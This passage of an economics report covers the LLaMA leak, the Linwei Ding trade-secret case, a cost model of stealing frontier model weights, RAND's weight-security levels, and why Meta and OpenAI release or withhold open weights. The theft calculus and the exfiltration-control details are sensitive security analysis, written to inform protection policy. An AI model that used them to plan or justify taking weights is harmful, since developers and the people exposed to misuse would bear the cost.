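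A legal right to distil every model after six months would also give developers a stronger reason to keep their best models for their own products, where no licence would apply. Tan's start-ups would then have to learn from weaker ones. Regulators could require developers to sell access to their best models, but they would then have to set a price that covers part of the training cost, including failed experiments. Frontier developers' public accounts do not yet separate those costs by model.

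## Theft of weights and know-how: the LLaMA leak and the Linwei Ding case

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model, alter it or train it further without the developer knowing, whereas a distiller learns only from the model's answers. The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, which Meta had already shared with researchers. The best-documented criminal case over AI secrets, against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concerned chips and computing systems.

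### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It described its methods in a paper but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a ban on commercial use. A week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process and said it would keep sharing the models with researchers. It sent takedown notices to sites that helped people download the weights, but it could not remove copies already on private computers.

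The LLaMA paper reports that the final training run of the largest version took about a million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $2 million at $2 an hour. Within days of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. The same month, Stanford researchers turned the smallest version into a passable chatbot for under $600 by training it on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written.

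Meta lost little money, because it was not selling LLaMA. If anyone lost sales because of the leak, it was probably firms that charged for models of similar quality, although the licence still barred commercial use. That June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, complained to Meta that criminals could use the model for fraud and malware. Prosecutors brought no public charges over the leak.

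Meta had relied on each approved researcher to keep a complete copy of the model private. One careless recipient could expose it, and every new recipient added to the risk.

### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he moved more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

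The documents described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and a custom network card. They also covered the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training and running large models. None of the trade secrets the Justice Department described was a set of weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's system. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, within two weeks of his resignation.

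### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, with one count of each crime for every category of secret. Only economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, and that difference decided the rest of the case.

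On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had charged Ding over files he took up to April 2023, but their evidence that he meant to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that September and October, and Chhabria doubted that they had proved a link. In his view the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

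Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction.

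Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and citing the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). The argument has some economic force because information is non-rival. Google still had every document after Ding copied it, and could lose only whatever profit a competitor later took. But a court that measures theft by realised loss will punish a failed thief lightly, however much the information might have been worth to someone better able to use it.

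On 19 October the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities, including Ding's backers, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it might one day apply to distillation. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

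### Incidents short of weight theft

No developer or government publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, but several incidents came close enough to show the kinds of exposure involved.

In April 2026 a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission on the day the company announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The report does not suggest that they copied the model. In March 2026, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology.

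No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief can use a copy privately without disrupting the developer's service, and a developer that discovers the theft may not announce it. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it only from the press, as ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) recounts.

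### The thief's calculation

A thief who wants money from a stolen model gains

V − K − C − p × L,

where V is the value of using the model over its remaining life, K is the cost of the chips and power to run it, C is the cost of the theft, p is the chance of being caught and L is the loss if that happens. The price of training does not appear, because the thief never pays it.

Suppose a version earns its developer $20 million a week at the end of its launch ramp. On OpenRouter, a frontier version loses about 7 percent of its revenue share each week, so after twenty weeks it has lost about three quarters of that share. If the whole market grows by 2 percent a week, the version's revenue falls by about 5 percent a week. Its future sales are worth $400 million at the end of the ramp, $147 million after twenty weeks and $54 million after forty.

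Suppose a thief wins a tenth of these sales and spends 40 percent of that revenue on chips and power. Suppose also that the theft costs $1 million and carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million to fines, lawsuits and seized equipment.

| Thief starts selling (millions of dollars) | V | K | C + p × L | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the launch ramp | 40.0 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
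| 20 weeks later | 14.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 40 weeks later | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The thief has to find chips and customers before it earns anything, and the stolen model loses much of its value with each month of preparation. A tenth of the sales is also a generous assumption, because large companies would not knowingly buy a stolen model, and a thief who sold it widely would soon attract the developer's attention. The thief also competes with legal models. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Exponential View, observes that a laptop can now run an open model that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. After six months, then, a buyer has little reason to pay for the stolen version.

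A company that trains its own models might gain more from the theft. It could train the stolen weights further or use their outputs to train its own models. It would see every token probability, and the developer couldn't cut it off by closing its accounts. For such a company, V is roughly the cost of the research and training it avoids, which could be far more than it could earn by reselling answers. But that saving also shrinks as training gets cheaper.

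### Stolen weights still need chips

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that weights could become less worth stealing if developers scale up inference, the computation used to answer each request, instead of training. Developers had traditionally improved models by using more computation to train them, but newer reasoning models also improve when they use more computation on each request, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. Ord considered a future in which training computation stays near the level of GPT-4 while inference for each task grows a hundredfold.

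In that future, a thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated would fall by three quarters each year. A run that once cost $100 million would cost about $25 million after a year and $6 million after two. The thief would still have to pay for all the inference, and Ord concluded that this would cost much more than the avoided training if the thief served the model on anything like the scale of the leading ones.

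Spending in 2025 partly supports this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference, more than six times what it spent on the final training runs of that year's model versions. A thief who wanted to match Anthropic's service would still have had to pay for inference, so skipping the final runs would have saved only the smaller expense. But Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in total on research and training compute, and a thief with the finished weights would have avoided paying for the failed experiments too.

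The conclusion also depends on how developers use the extra inference. Ord separately considers its use during training, to produce better examples for the next model to learn from, and calls the effects of this on governance more ambiguous. The effect on theft seems fairly clear, though, because the more of that work a developer stores in the weights, the more a thief gains by taking them.

### A state with a few important uses

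Ord limited his point about cost to thieves who serve a model widely, which a government may not plan to do. An intelligence agency might need 10 billion tokens to look for flaws in an adversary's software, which would cost $40,000 at $4 per million for chips and power. A commercial thief that served 100 trillion tokens would pay $400 million. If every task took a hundred times as much computation, the agency would pay $4 million and the commercial thief $40 billion.

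High inference costs therefore protect a developer against competitors much better than against governments. Ord raises the possibility that someone could multiply inference by a very large factor for a small number of important tasks. But he adds that many techniques stop helping beyond some point, and that getting past it takes substantial work by researchers. So a state with stolen weights but few skilled staff might not gain much from 100,000 times the usual computation.

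One government already uses a frontier model on its own machines, with the developer's consent. *The classified frontier* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative carried the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked cases, under armed guard, because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a network cut off from the outside. Los Alamos can therefore query a capable model without OpenAI seeing the queries, an ability that a foreign agency might steal weights to get.

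Most of the other terms in the calculation also favour a state. Its officers rarely face trial, so L is mainly the risk of sanctions and damaged relations. An agency has no customers, so lost market share doesn't matter to it. A stolen model still ages in a different sense, because defenders can use the same model, or a better one, to fix software flaws before the agency exploits them. *The classified frontier* reports that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. An agency that stole its weights would gain most in the weeks before software makers fixed them.

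### Why developers may protect weights too little

A developer pays the whole cost of security but bears only part of the harm from theft. Suppose a measure costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 10 percent. With the thief in the table who starts after twenty weeks, the developer loses $14.7 million in sales and saves $5.9 million in serving costs, a net loss of $8.8 million. The measure then saves the developer about $0.9 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer will not buy it. If the thief's customers also do $200 million of damage to other people, the measure saves society almost $21 million on average.

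The developer has a better reason to guard against a public leak. If free copies wiped out the version's remaining sales, the developer would lose about $88 million, and the same measure would save it $8.8 million. The gap between the developer's loss and the harm to others is widest when a state quietly copies the file and takes no customers. The developer might never notice any loss, while the people whose systems the state attacks could suffer greatly.

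Rapid depreciation further weakens the incentive to protect weights, since a developer loses less from the theft of a version that rivals are about to displace. Security measures also slow a company's own staff, which is a disadvantage when competitors release new versions every few weeks.

Developers do have some private incentives to protect their weights. A developer that suffers a serious theft could lose the trust of companies that send it their private data, and the systems that protect weights often protect that data too. American trade secret law covers only owners who take reasonable measures to keep a secret, so careless developers risk losing its protection.

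The argument also assumes that theft harms third parties on balance. The LLaMA leak gave students and hobbyists a model they could study and adapt, and Arrow's point that information does the most good when everyone has it applies to leaked information too. If those gains exceeded the harm from misuse, Meta would have had too much reason to protect LLaMA, not too little. The case for stronger security is most convincing for models that can do serious damage, because the harm from a few malicious users could exceed the benefit to many harmless ones.

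### RAND's levels and later commitments

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, is the main attempt to say how much security is enough. It identifies 38 kinds of attack, groups potential attackers by their resources, and defines five security levels, each meant to stop attackers up to a given strength.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources of the attacker |
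|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

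The study warned that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require large investments starting immediately. It described the fifth level as out of reach at the time and said developers would need help from national security agencies to get there. Its priorities included keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing how many people could access them. This advice conflicts with what makes weights so valuable, which is that a developer can serve more customers by putting copies in more data centres.

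In the month RAND published the study, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to invest in protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. Google DeepMind tied the protection it recommends to RAND's security levels in February 2025, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place for Claude Opus 4, aimed mainly at attackers other than states.

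One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 file, at 810 gigabytes, would take 34 days to leave through a connection limited to one gigabyte an hour, which gives the developer time to notice. Such a limit does little to protect documents, because 14,000 pages of plain text would go through in a few minutes.

Governments have since made some of these promises compulsory. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on. A California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law names a RAND level, so developers have considerable freedom to decide what protection is adequate, and their own losses will influence that decision.

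*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 proposal, focuses on models that developers use internally before release, or never release at all. Under the proposal, companies would commit jointly to stronger default security for any internal model that is riskier than their best public one. A joint commitment would reduce the disadvantage of delay, because no company would fall behind for taking precautions that its rivals skipped. The proposal also covers models that thieves have strong reason to steal, since an unreleased model has lost none of its value and outsiders have no other way to get its answers.

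### Know-how lasts longer and leaves with people

If the OpenRouter estimates are right, know-how keeps its value much longer than weights. Year-old weights are obsolete, but a thief may still learn a good deal from year-old notes on how to organise a training run.

Know-how is also harder to use than weights. A buyer with suitable chips can load a stolen set of weights and have a working product. Ding's documents described systems that would take chip designers, manufacturers, a data centre and years of engineering to reproduce. According to his lawyers, the judge thought he seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft itself "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In Teece's terms, Ding had the innovation but almost none of the complementary assets. An established chip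 company might have got far more from the same documents.

Ding copied the part of Google's know-how that the company had written down. A developer can limit who reads such documents, but engineers who can't read each other's work repeat each other's mistakes.

Employees also leave with knowledge in their heads, and the law only partly restricts this. California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer may leave one AI laboratory for another and keep using general skills learned at the first. Taking files is a crime, though the penalties have been modest. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who had worked on self-driving cars, to 18 months in prison for taking a trade secret when he left. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the US Department of Justice. President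 Trump pardoned Levandowski a few months later.

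## Releasing weights for free: Meta from Llama to Muse

Distillers and thieves benefit from a model without its developer's consent, but some developers give their weights away. Meta published the weights of its main language models from 2023 to 2025, then launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. OpenAI had published no language model's weights since 2019, but in August 2025 it released the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. Neither company has switched completely, as each has published weaker models and kept its best ones closed.

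### Why Meta opened Llama

Meta had restricted the first LLaMA to researchers, but in July 2023, within months of the leak, it let anyone download Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use by all but the very largest companies. That year Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect Llama to bring in "a large amount of revenue in the near term" (quoted in Habibi 2025, *Open Sourcing GPTs*).

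Llama 3 followed in 2024. In an open letter published with its largest version, Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", a remark that *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) also cites. He complained that Apple's control of its phones had held back Meta's apps, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He also hoped Llama would become the industry standard.

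The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to rank it, according to *Life After Llama*. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

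### Muse Spark and what followed

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers only, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open, with limits on the largest companies |
| 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Open, with similar limits |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open, with similar limits |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, standard permissive licence |
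| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with limits on companies above a revenue threshold |

Meta put Muse Spark in its own assistant and gave API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

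Outsiders offered other explanations for the closure. The Decoder thought Meta's enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself. The Next Web (2026) thought Meta wanted to keep its innovations from rivals while it tried to catch up with them. Meta had also been behind when it published Llama, so the wish to catch up can't fully explain the closure. The change in its business is easier to document. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) advertises Muse Ember as offering more intelligence per dollar than small models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such advertising shows that Meta is selling access to models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business.

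On 10 August 2026 Meta again published weights, for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). The same day Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of wide access, writing that it seemed "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). He also defended distillation on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe" (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*).

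Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token, and fits on two high-end desktop computers. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wants "everyone to have access to the best models". Days earlier, it had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, without releasing the weights.

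### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a complement to its paid service, for customers who need to run a model on their own machines. It also wanted developers to have an American alternative to Chinese open models.

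The release cost OpenAI little in lost sales. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model roughly matched o4-mini, one of the company's cheaper paid models. Two days later, OpenAI began selling GPT-5, which was much better, and kept its weights closed.

### What a developer weighs

A developer gains from publishing a model's weights if

C + U + P + T > A + H.

The costs of releasing the weights are A, the profit the firm would have made by selling access, and H, the harm from rivals who build on the weights. The benefits are C, extra profit in its other businesses; U, the value of improvements that outsiders make; P, the gain from pushing down rivals' prices; and T, the gain in recruitment and in influence over technical standards.

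Releasing the same model's weights for free can be profitable for one company and not for another. Suppose a developer that released its model would give up $500 million it could earn by selling access and lose $100 million of profit on its other products to rivals. A company that makes $60 billion a year in advertising profit would break even if the release raised that profit by 1 percent. A start-up that sells only access has no other profit that the release could raise to make up the lost $500 million.

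The other gains are harder to measure. A free model limits what rivals can charge for models of similar quality, leaving them less money to compete with. A company that influences standards benefits because engineers learn tools built around its model and outside programmers maintain those tools. Openness may also attract researchers who want others to use their work, but recruitment was still expensive for Meta. *Life After Llama* reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars during the company's 2025 hiring spree.

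Some evidence on outside improvements comes from Habibi, who compared the weekly activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. After Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the comparison group, depending on the method. The estimate was smaller but still positive when Habibi looked only at the weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4.

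This was a very busy period for language-model research, and Habibi is cautious about calling the effect causal. Also, the public got LLaMA through the leak rather than from Meta, so the increase may reflect the effect of a leak as much as that of a release. No one, including Meta, can be sure how much of the extra work helped Meta.

### The size of the lead

Habibi also studied which models developers release, using 86 models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each model, Habibi calculated its lead, meaning its score minus that of the best open model available at the time, and estimated

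chance of release = constant − 0.010 × lead + effects of the type of developer.

A 10-point larger lead is associated with a chance of release about 10 percentage points lower. The model's own score makes no difference once the lead is accounted for. For-profit developers were 18 percentage points less likely than non-profits to release a model, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, making them about as likely as non-profits.

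Habibi explains the difference between companies by how many applications each one owns. Outsiders improve an open model, and the owner benefits in proportion to how many applications it has. A small company has few applications to improve, so it prefers licence fees. A company that owned nearly all the applications would have few outsiders to learn from. As a simplified example with invented numbers, let s be the company's share of all applications, let outside work be worth 100 × s × (1 − s) to it, and let lost licence fees be 20 × (1 − s).

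| Share of applications | Value of outside work | Lost licence fees | Net gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | −9 |
| 30% | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| 60% | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Meta's two launches in October 2026 are a good test of how a lead affects the decision to publish weights, because the same company made both in the same month. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Wonder behind only one Anthropic model on traditional tests, and Meta kept it closed. He ranks Muse Spark Open below Chinese open models released in July and August, so Meta gave up no lead by publishing it. The lack of a lead also explains the release of gpt-oss, whose larger version was rated slightly behind the best Chinese open models at the time of its release by Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking organisation.

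In Habibi's terms, the more plausible reason for Meta's reversal is that licence fees became worth something to Meta once it had a model that customers might pay for. Company size does not explain the reversal, since Meta was a large technology company throughout. The regression is a loose guide to later models. It accounts for only 37 percent of the variation, and the best models now score around 90 out of 100 on MMLU, so a 10-point lead over a good open model is no longer possible.

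*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by theory. In its model, one company builds a general model and another adapts it for customers. The first company prefers to stay closed when its model is good enough to earn fees without the second company's improvements. It partly opens a weaker model, because otherwise nobody would bother to adapt it. The paper gives the example of Google, which releases small open models alongside its closed flagships.

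### Long-term gains

Jamison and Yu asked whether openness pays for itself immediately. They collected monthly counts of the developers who built on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen group and OpenAI. The counts came from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and ran from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six items: weights, licence, training data, design, freedom to adapt the model, and freedom to run it.

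More open models attracted more developers, but the effect shrank with quality:

effect of openness on adoption = 6.45 − 14.92 × quality.

Quality is a test index that runs from 0.01 to 0.575 in the sample. At the median quality of 0.17, replacing a restrictive licence with a standard one raises the odds of adoption by about 39 percent. The effect falls to zero at a quality of 0.43 and is negative for better models. Jamison and Yu suggest that the freedom to run the best models themselves matters less to developers because few have the hardware.

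They then assumed that each company chooses the degree of openness that maximises its profit, so the short-term and long-term gains from a little more openness must together equal its cost. Short-term gains came to less than half of the cost, so they attributed the rest to long-term gains. In their account, developers who build on one version produce data and reveal faults that help the company improve the next. Having a hundred more such developers was associated with a 0.05 rise in the next version's quality.

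The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Every model in the sample has published weights, so the study compares degrees of openness, not open models with closed ones. The estimated long-term gain is also mostly whatever the study's other factors leave unexplained, so if Zuckerberg opened Llama partly from conviction, or by mistake, the method would count that as expected future profit.

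The estimates are also fragile. To estimate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu assumed a short-term value of 2.5 per adopter. They then used that cost to estimate the same value and got 0.03. The procedure was too numerically unstable for them to repeat both steps until the two values agreed.

Meta's estimated short-term gain was indistinguishable from zero, which fits what Zuckerberg said in 2023. Its reversal suggests that it lowered its estimate of the long-term gain. Llama had a very large following, but Llama 4 disappointed, and Meta described Muse as a ground-up overhaul. A company that rebuilds its models has less use for what outsiders learned about the old ones. This explanation works less well for gpt-oss, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 before it could learn anything from users of the free models. Later OpenAI models could have benefited, but OpenAI said it released the free models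 to reach customers it could not otherwise serve and to compete with Chinese models.

### Customers who have learned to use a model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, tie openness to what they call a data flywheel. They use the term for a customer getting better at working with a model, though it usually means that a model improves as more people use it. A company that builds a product on a model learns how the model behaves and where it fails, so adapting it further becomes cheaper and switching to a rival becomes less attractive.

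Their model has two periods. In the first, a developer sets its licence fee and its openness, η. More openness makes the model cheaper for the customer to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But it also makes a rival's model cheaper to adapt in the second period. The developer keeps the customer if

k × use in the first period ≥ η,

where k measures how much the customer learns from use. The results below follow from one set of values that Xu and colleagues use for illustration, with openness capped at 1.5.

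| Strength of learning, k | First-period openness | First-period fee | Keeps the customer? | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.50 | No | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.50 | Yes | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.50 | Yes | 9.0 |

Xu and colleagues describe three strategies. With weak learning, the developer will lose the customer anyway, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can (Harvest). With moderate learning, it can keep the customer only by telling rivals little (Defend). With strong learning, it can be open and charge a low fee (Dominate). They give OpenAI as the example of Defend and Meta's Llama as the example of Dominate.

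By this reasoning, Meta closed Muse Spark because its hold on customers had weakened from strong to middling. That is possible, since customers disappointed by Llama 4 had good alternatives. But the theoretical model assumes one product per developer, while Meta and OpenAI each have both open and closed models. It also assumes a developer can charge a fee at any level of openness. Anyone can run published weights without paying, so the developer of an open model usually has to rely on its licence to collect a fee.

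### Release cannot be undone

A developer can publish closed weights later, but it can't take back published ones, because every downloaded copy keeps working and its owner can pass it on. Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best models in 2026, but anyone can still use Llama 4.

The ability to wait therefore has its own value, which economists call option value. Suppose a release has a 70 percent chance of bringing a developer $60 million and a 30 percent chance of costing it $100 million, perhaps because customers turn out to be willing to pay for access. Releasing now is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100, or $12 million on average. If the developer waits until it knows whether it would gain or lose money, it releases only if it would gain.

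However, waiting reduces the gain from release when models age quickly. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the market share of a typical frontier version on OpenRouter, $30 million of it remains after twelve weeks and $15 million after twenty. Waiting twelve weeks is then worth 0.7 × $30 million, or $21 million, which is better than releasing at once, but waiting twenty weeks is worth only $10.5 million.

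Developers can also learn about a model's risks before they release it. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the original model's weights after judging that the copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. It recognised that it could not withdraw the model or add protections once people had downloaded it. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for the same reason, although users can remove such safeguards with further training.

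Because a release of weights is permanent, a business with its own copy can also safely spend more on adapting them. It doesn't have to worry, as it would with a closed model, that the owner will raise the price or withdraw the model. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, developers who relied on Llama lost the prospect of a free successor but could still use the Llama weights they had.

### Partial openness

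A developer can give up less than it would with a full release by publishing only some of what it has, or by publishing late.

Muse Spark Open's restrictive licence protects some of Meta's revenue. Lambert explains that companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they can offer the model in their products. Many small developers can therefore use it for free, while Meta can still charge the companies most able to pay. The licence also covers the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether others may train on them. That is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's principle about learning from anything one can observe.

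Lambert doubts that such terms have much effect. Hardly anyone complies with the rule that products must display the model's name, and no court has tested the licence. He thinks Meta will pursue only flagrant violations, and that an unusual licence could deter the users Meta is trying to win back.

By delaying the release of a model's weights, a developer can keep the model to itself while it earns the most. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is almost certainly Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta was already planning to open version 1.2 in August, so it had the model to itself for at least two months, and it released version 1.3 before the weights. In Habibi's theory, a developer can also keep a model closed for a time before outsiders start to improve it. The longer the developer waits, the less outsiders have to gain from working on an old model.

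A developer gives up the least by releasing its smaller models. Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer, where companies that sell access from data centres have few sales to lose. It can still attract programmers to Meta's tools, and some of them may later pay for larger models. Releasing a small model also helps rivals less, since those close to the frontier already have better ones.

### Whether free weights discourage investment

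Arrow's argument suggests the main economic objection to open release. If free models push prices down to the cost of running them, nobody can recover the cost of training. A company that releases its own weights accepts this for itself, but it also lowers the returns of companies that keep theirs private.

Catalini, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to work for Meta, replies that open weights change the direction of investment but not the incentive to invest. Like Teece, he expects the profit to go to the owners of scarce complementary assets, such as chips, customers and specialised data. Those owners gain when models are cheap and have their own reasons to pay for better ones.

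In the earlier example, a developer must capture a third of a model's total benefits to break even. If free rivals cut a specialist developer's share from 40 to 20 percent, it won't train the model. A cloud company that captures the same 20 percent from the model and another 15 percent from renting out the chips still would, though it would probably prefer models that use a lot of its chips. But if the benefits are spread over thousands of businesses and none captures a third, nobody trains the model unless they find a way to share the cost.

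Catalini's historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites estimates that American railways in 1890 earned their investors 3.5 percent a year while returning 48 percent to society, and notes that more than 100 railway companies went into receivership after the panic of 1893. This shows that others can gain greatly from an investment that disappoints its owners, but not that the owners would have built the railways had they known how low their returns would be.

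Habibi's theory lies between the two positions. When open models are mediocre, both small and large companies can profit by developing new ones. When open models are good, usually only large companies can, because they have enough applications to justify the cost. In that case, free weights reduce the number of companies that train models, even if total spending does not fall.

The objection is stronger when release is compulsory. Xu and colleagues find that a rule requiring full openness can backfire if customers are strongly attached to a developer. The developer would then lose its customer in the second period whatever it did, so it raises its fee in the first, and the customer invests less in adapting the model. With the values behind the table above, the rule reduces total welfare only when k is above 0.25, close to its maximum of about 0.27. However, their analysis leaves out the cost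 of training, so it can't show whether a developer that expected such a rule would build the next model at all.

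## Who earns money from free weights: open models on the inference market

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to a model whose weights are free. Competition between sellers should push the price down towards the cost of running the model, and buyers should then prefer it to a closed model of similar quality. By the summer of 2025 prices were low, but most buyers still used closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models performed about 90 percent as well as closed ones and cost 87 percent less to run, yet handled only about 20 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. In 2026 open models handled more than half of those tokens but still earned only a small share of the money.

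### The forgone savings

Nagle and Yue collected daily token counts and prices for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, using the lowest price when several hosts sold the same model. The average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The 90 percent figure comes from comparing average scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

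To estimate what buyers lost by staying with closed models, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test score in the same week. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B answered 75 percent of the GPQA questions correctly and cost $0.18 per million tokens. GPT-4.1 answered 67 percent correctly and cost $2.00, but customers used it far more. Nagle and Yue recalculated 14 weeks of spending as if customers had replaced each beaten model with a better open one. Spending would have fallen by 57 to 80 percent, depending on the test and the choice of replacement, with a median of 70.6 percent. Applying the median to an estimated $35.1 billion world market for access through programming interfaces, they put buyers' loss at $24.8 billion for 2025.

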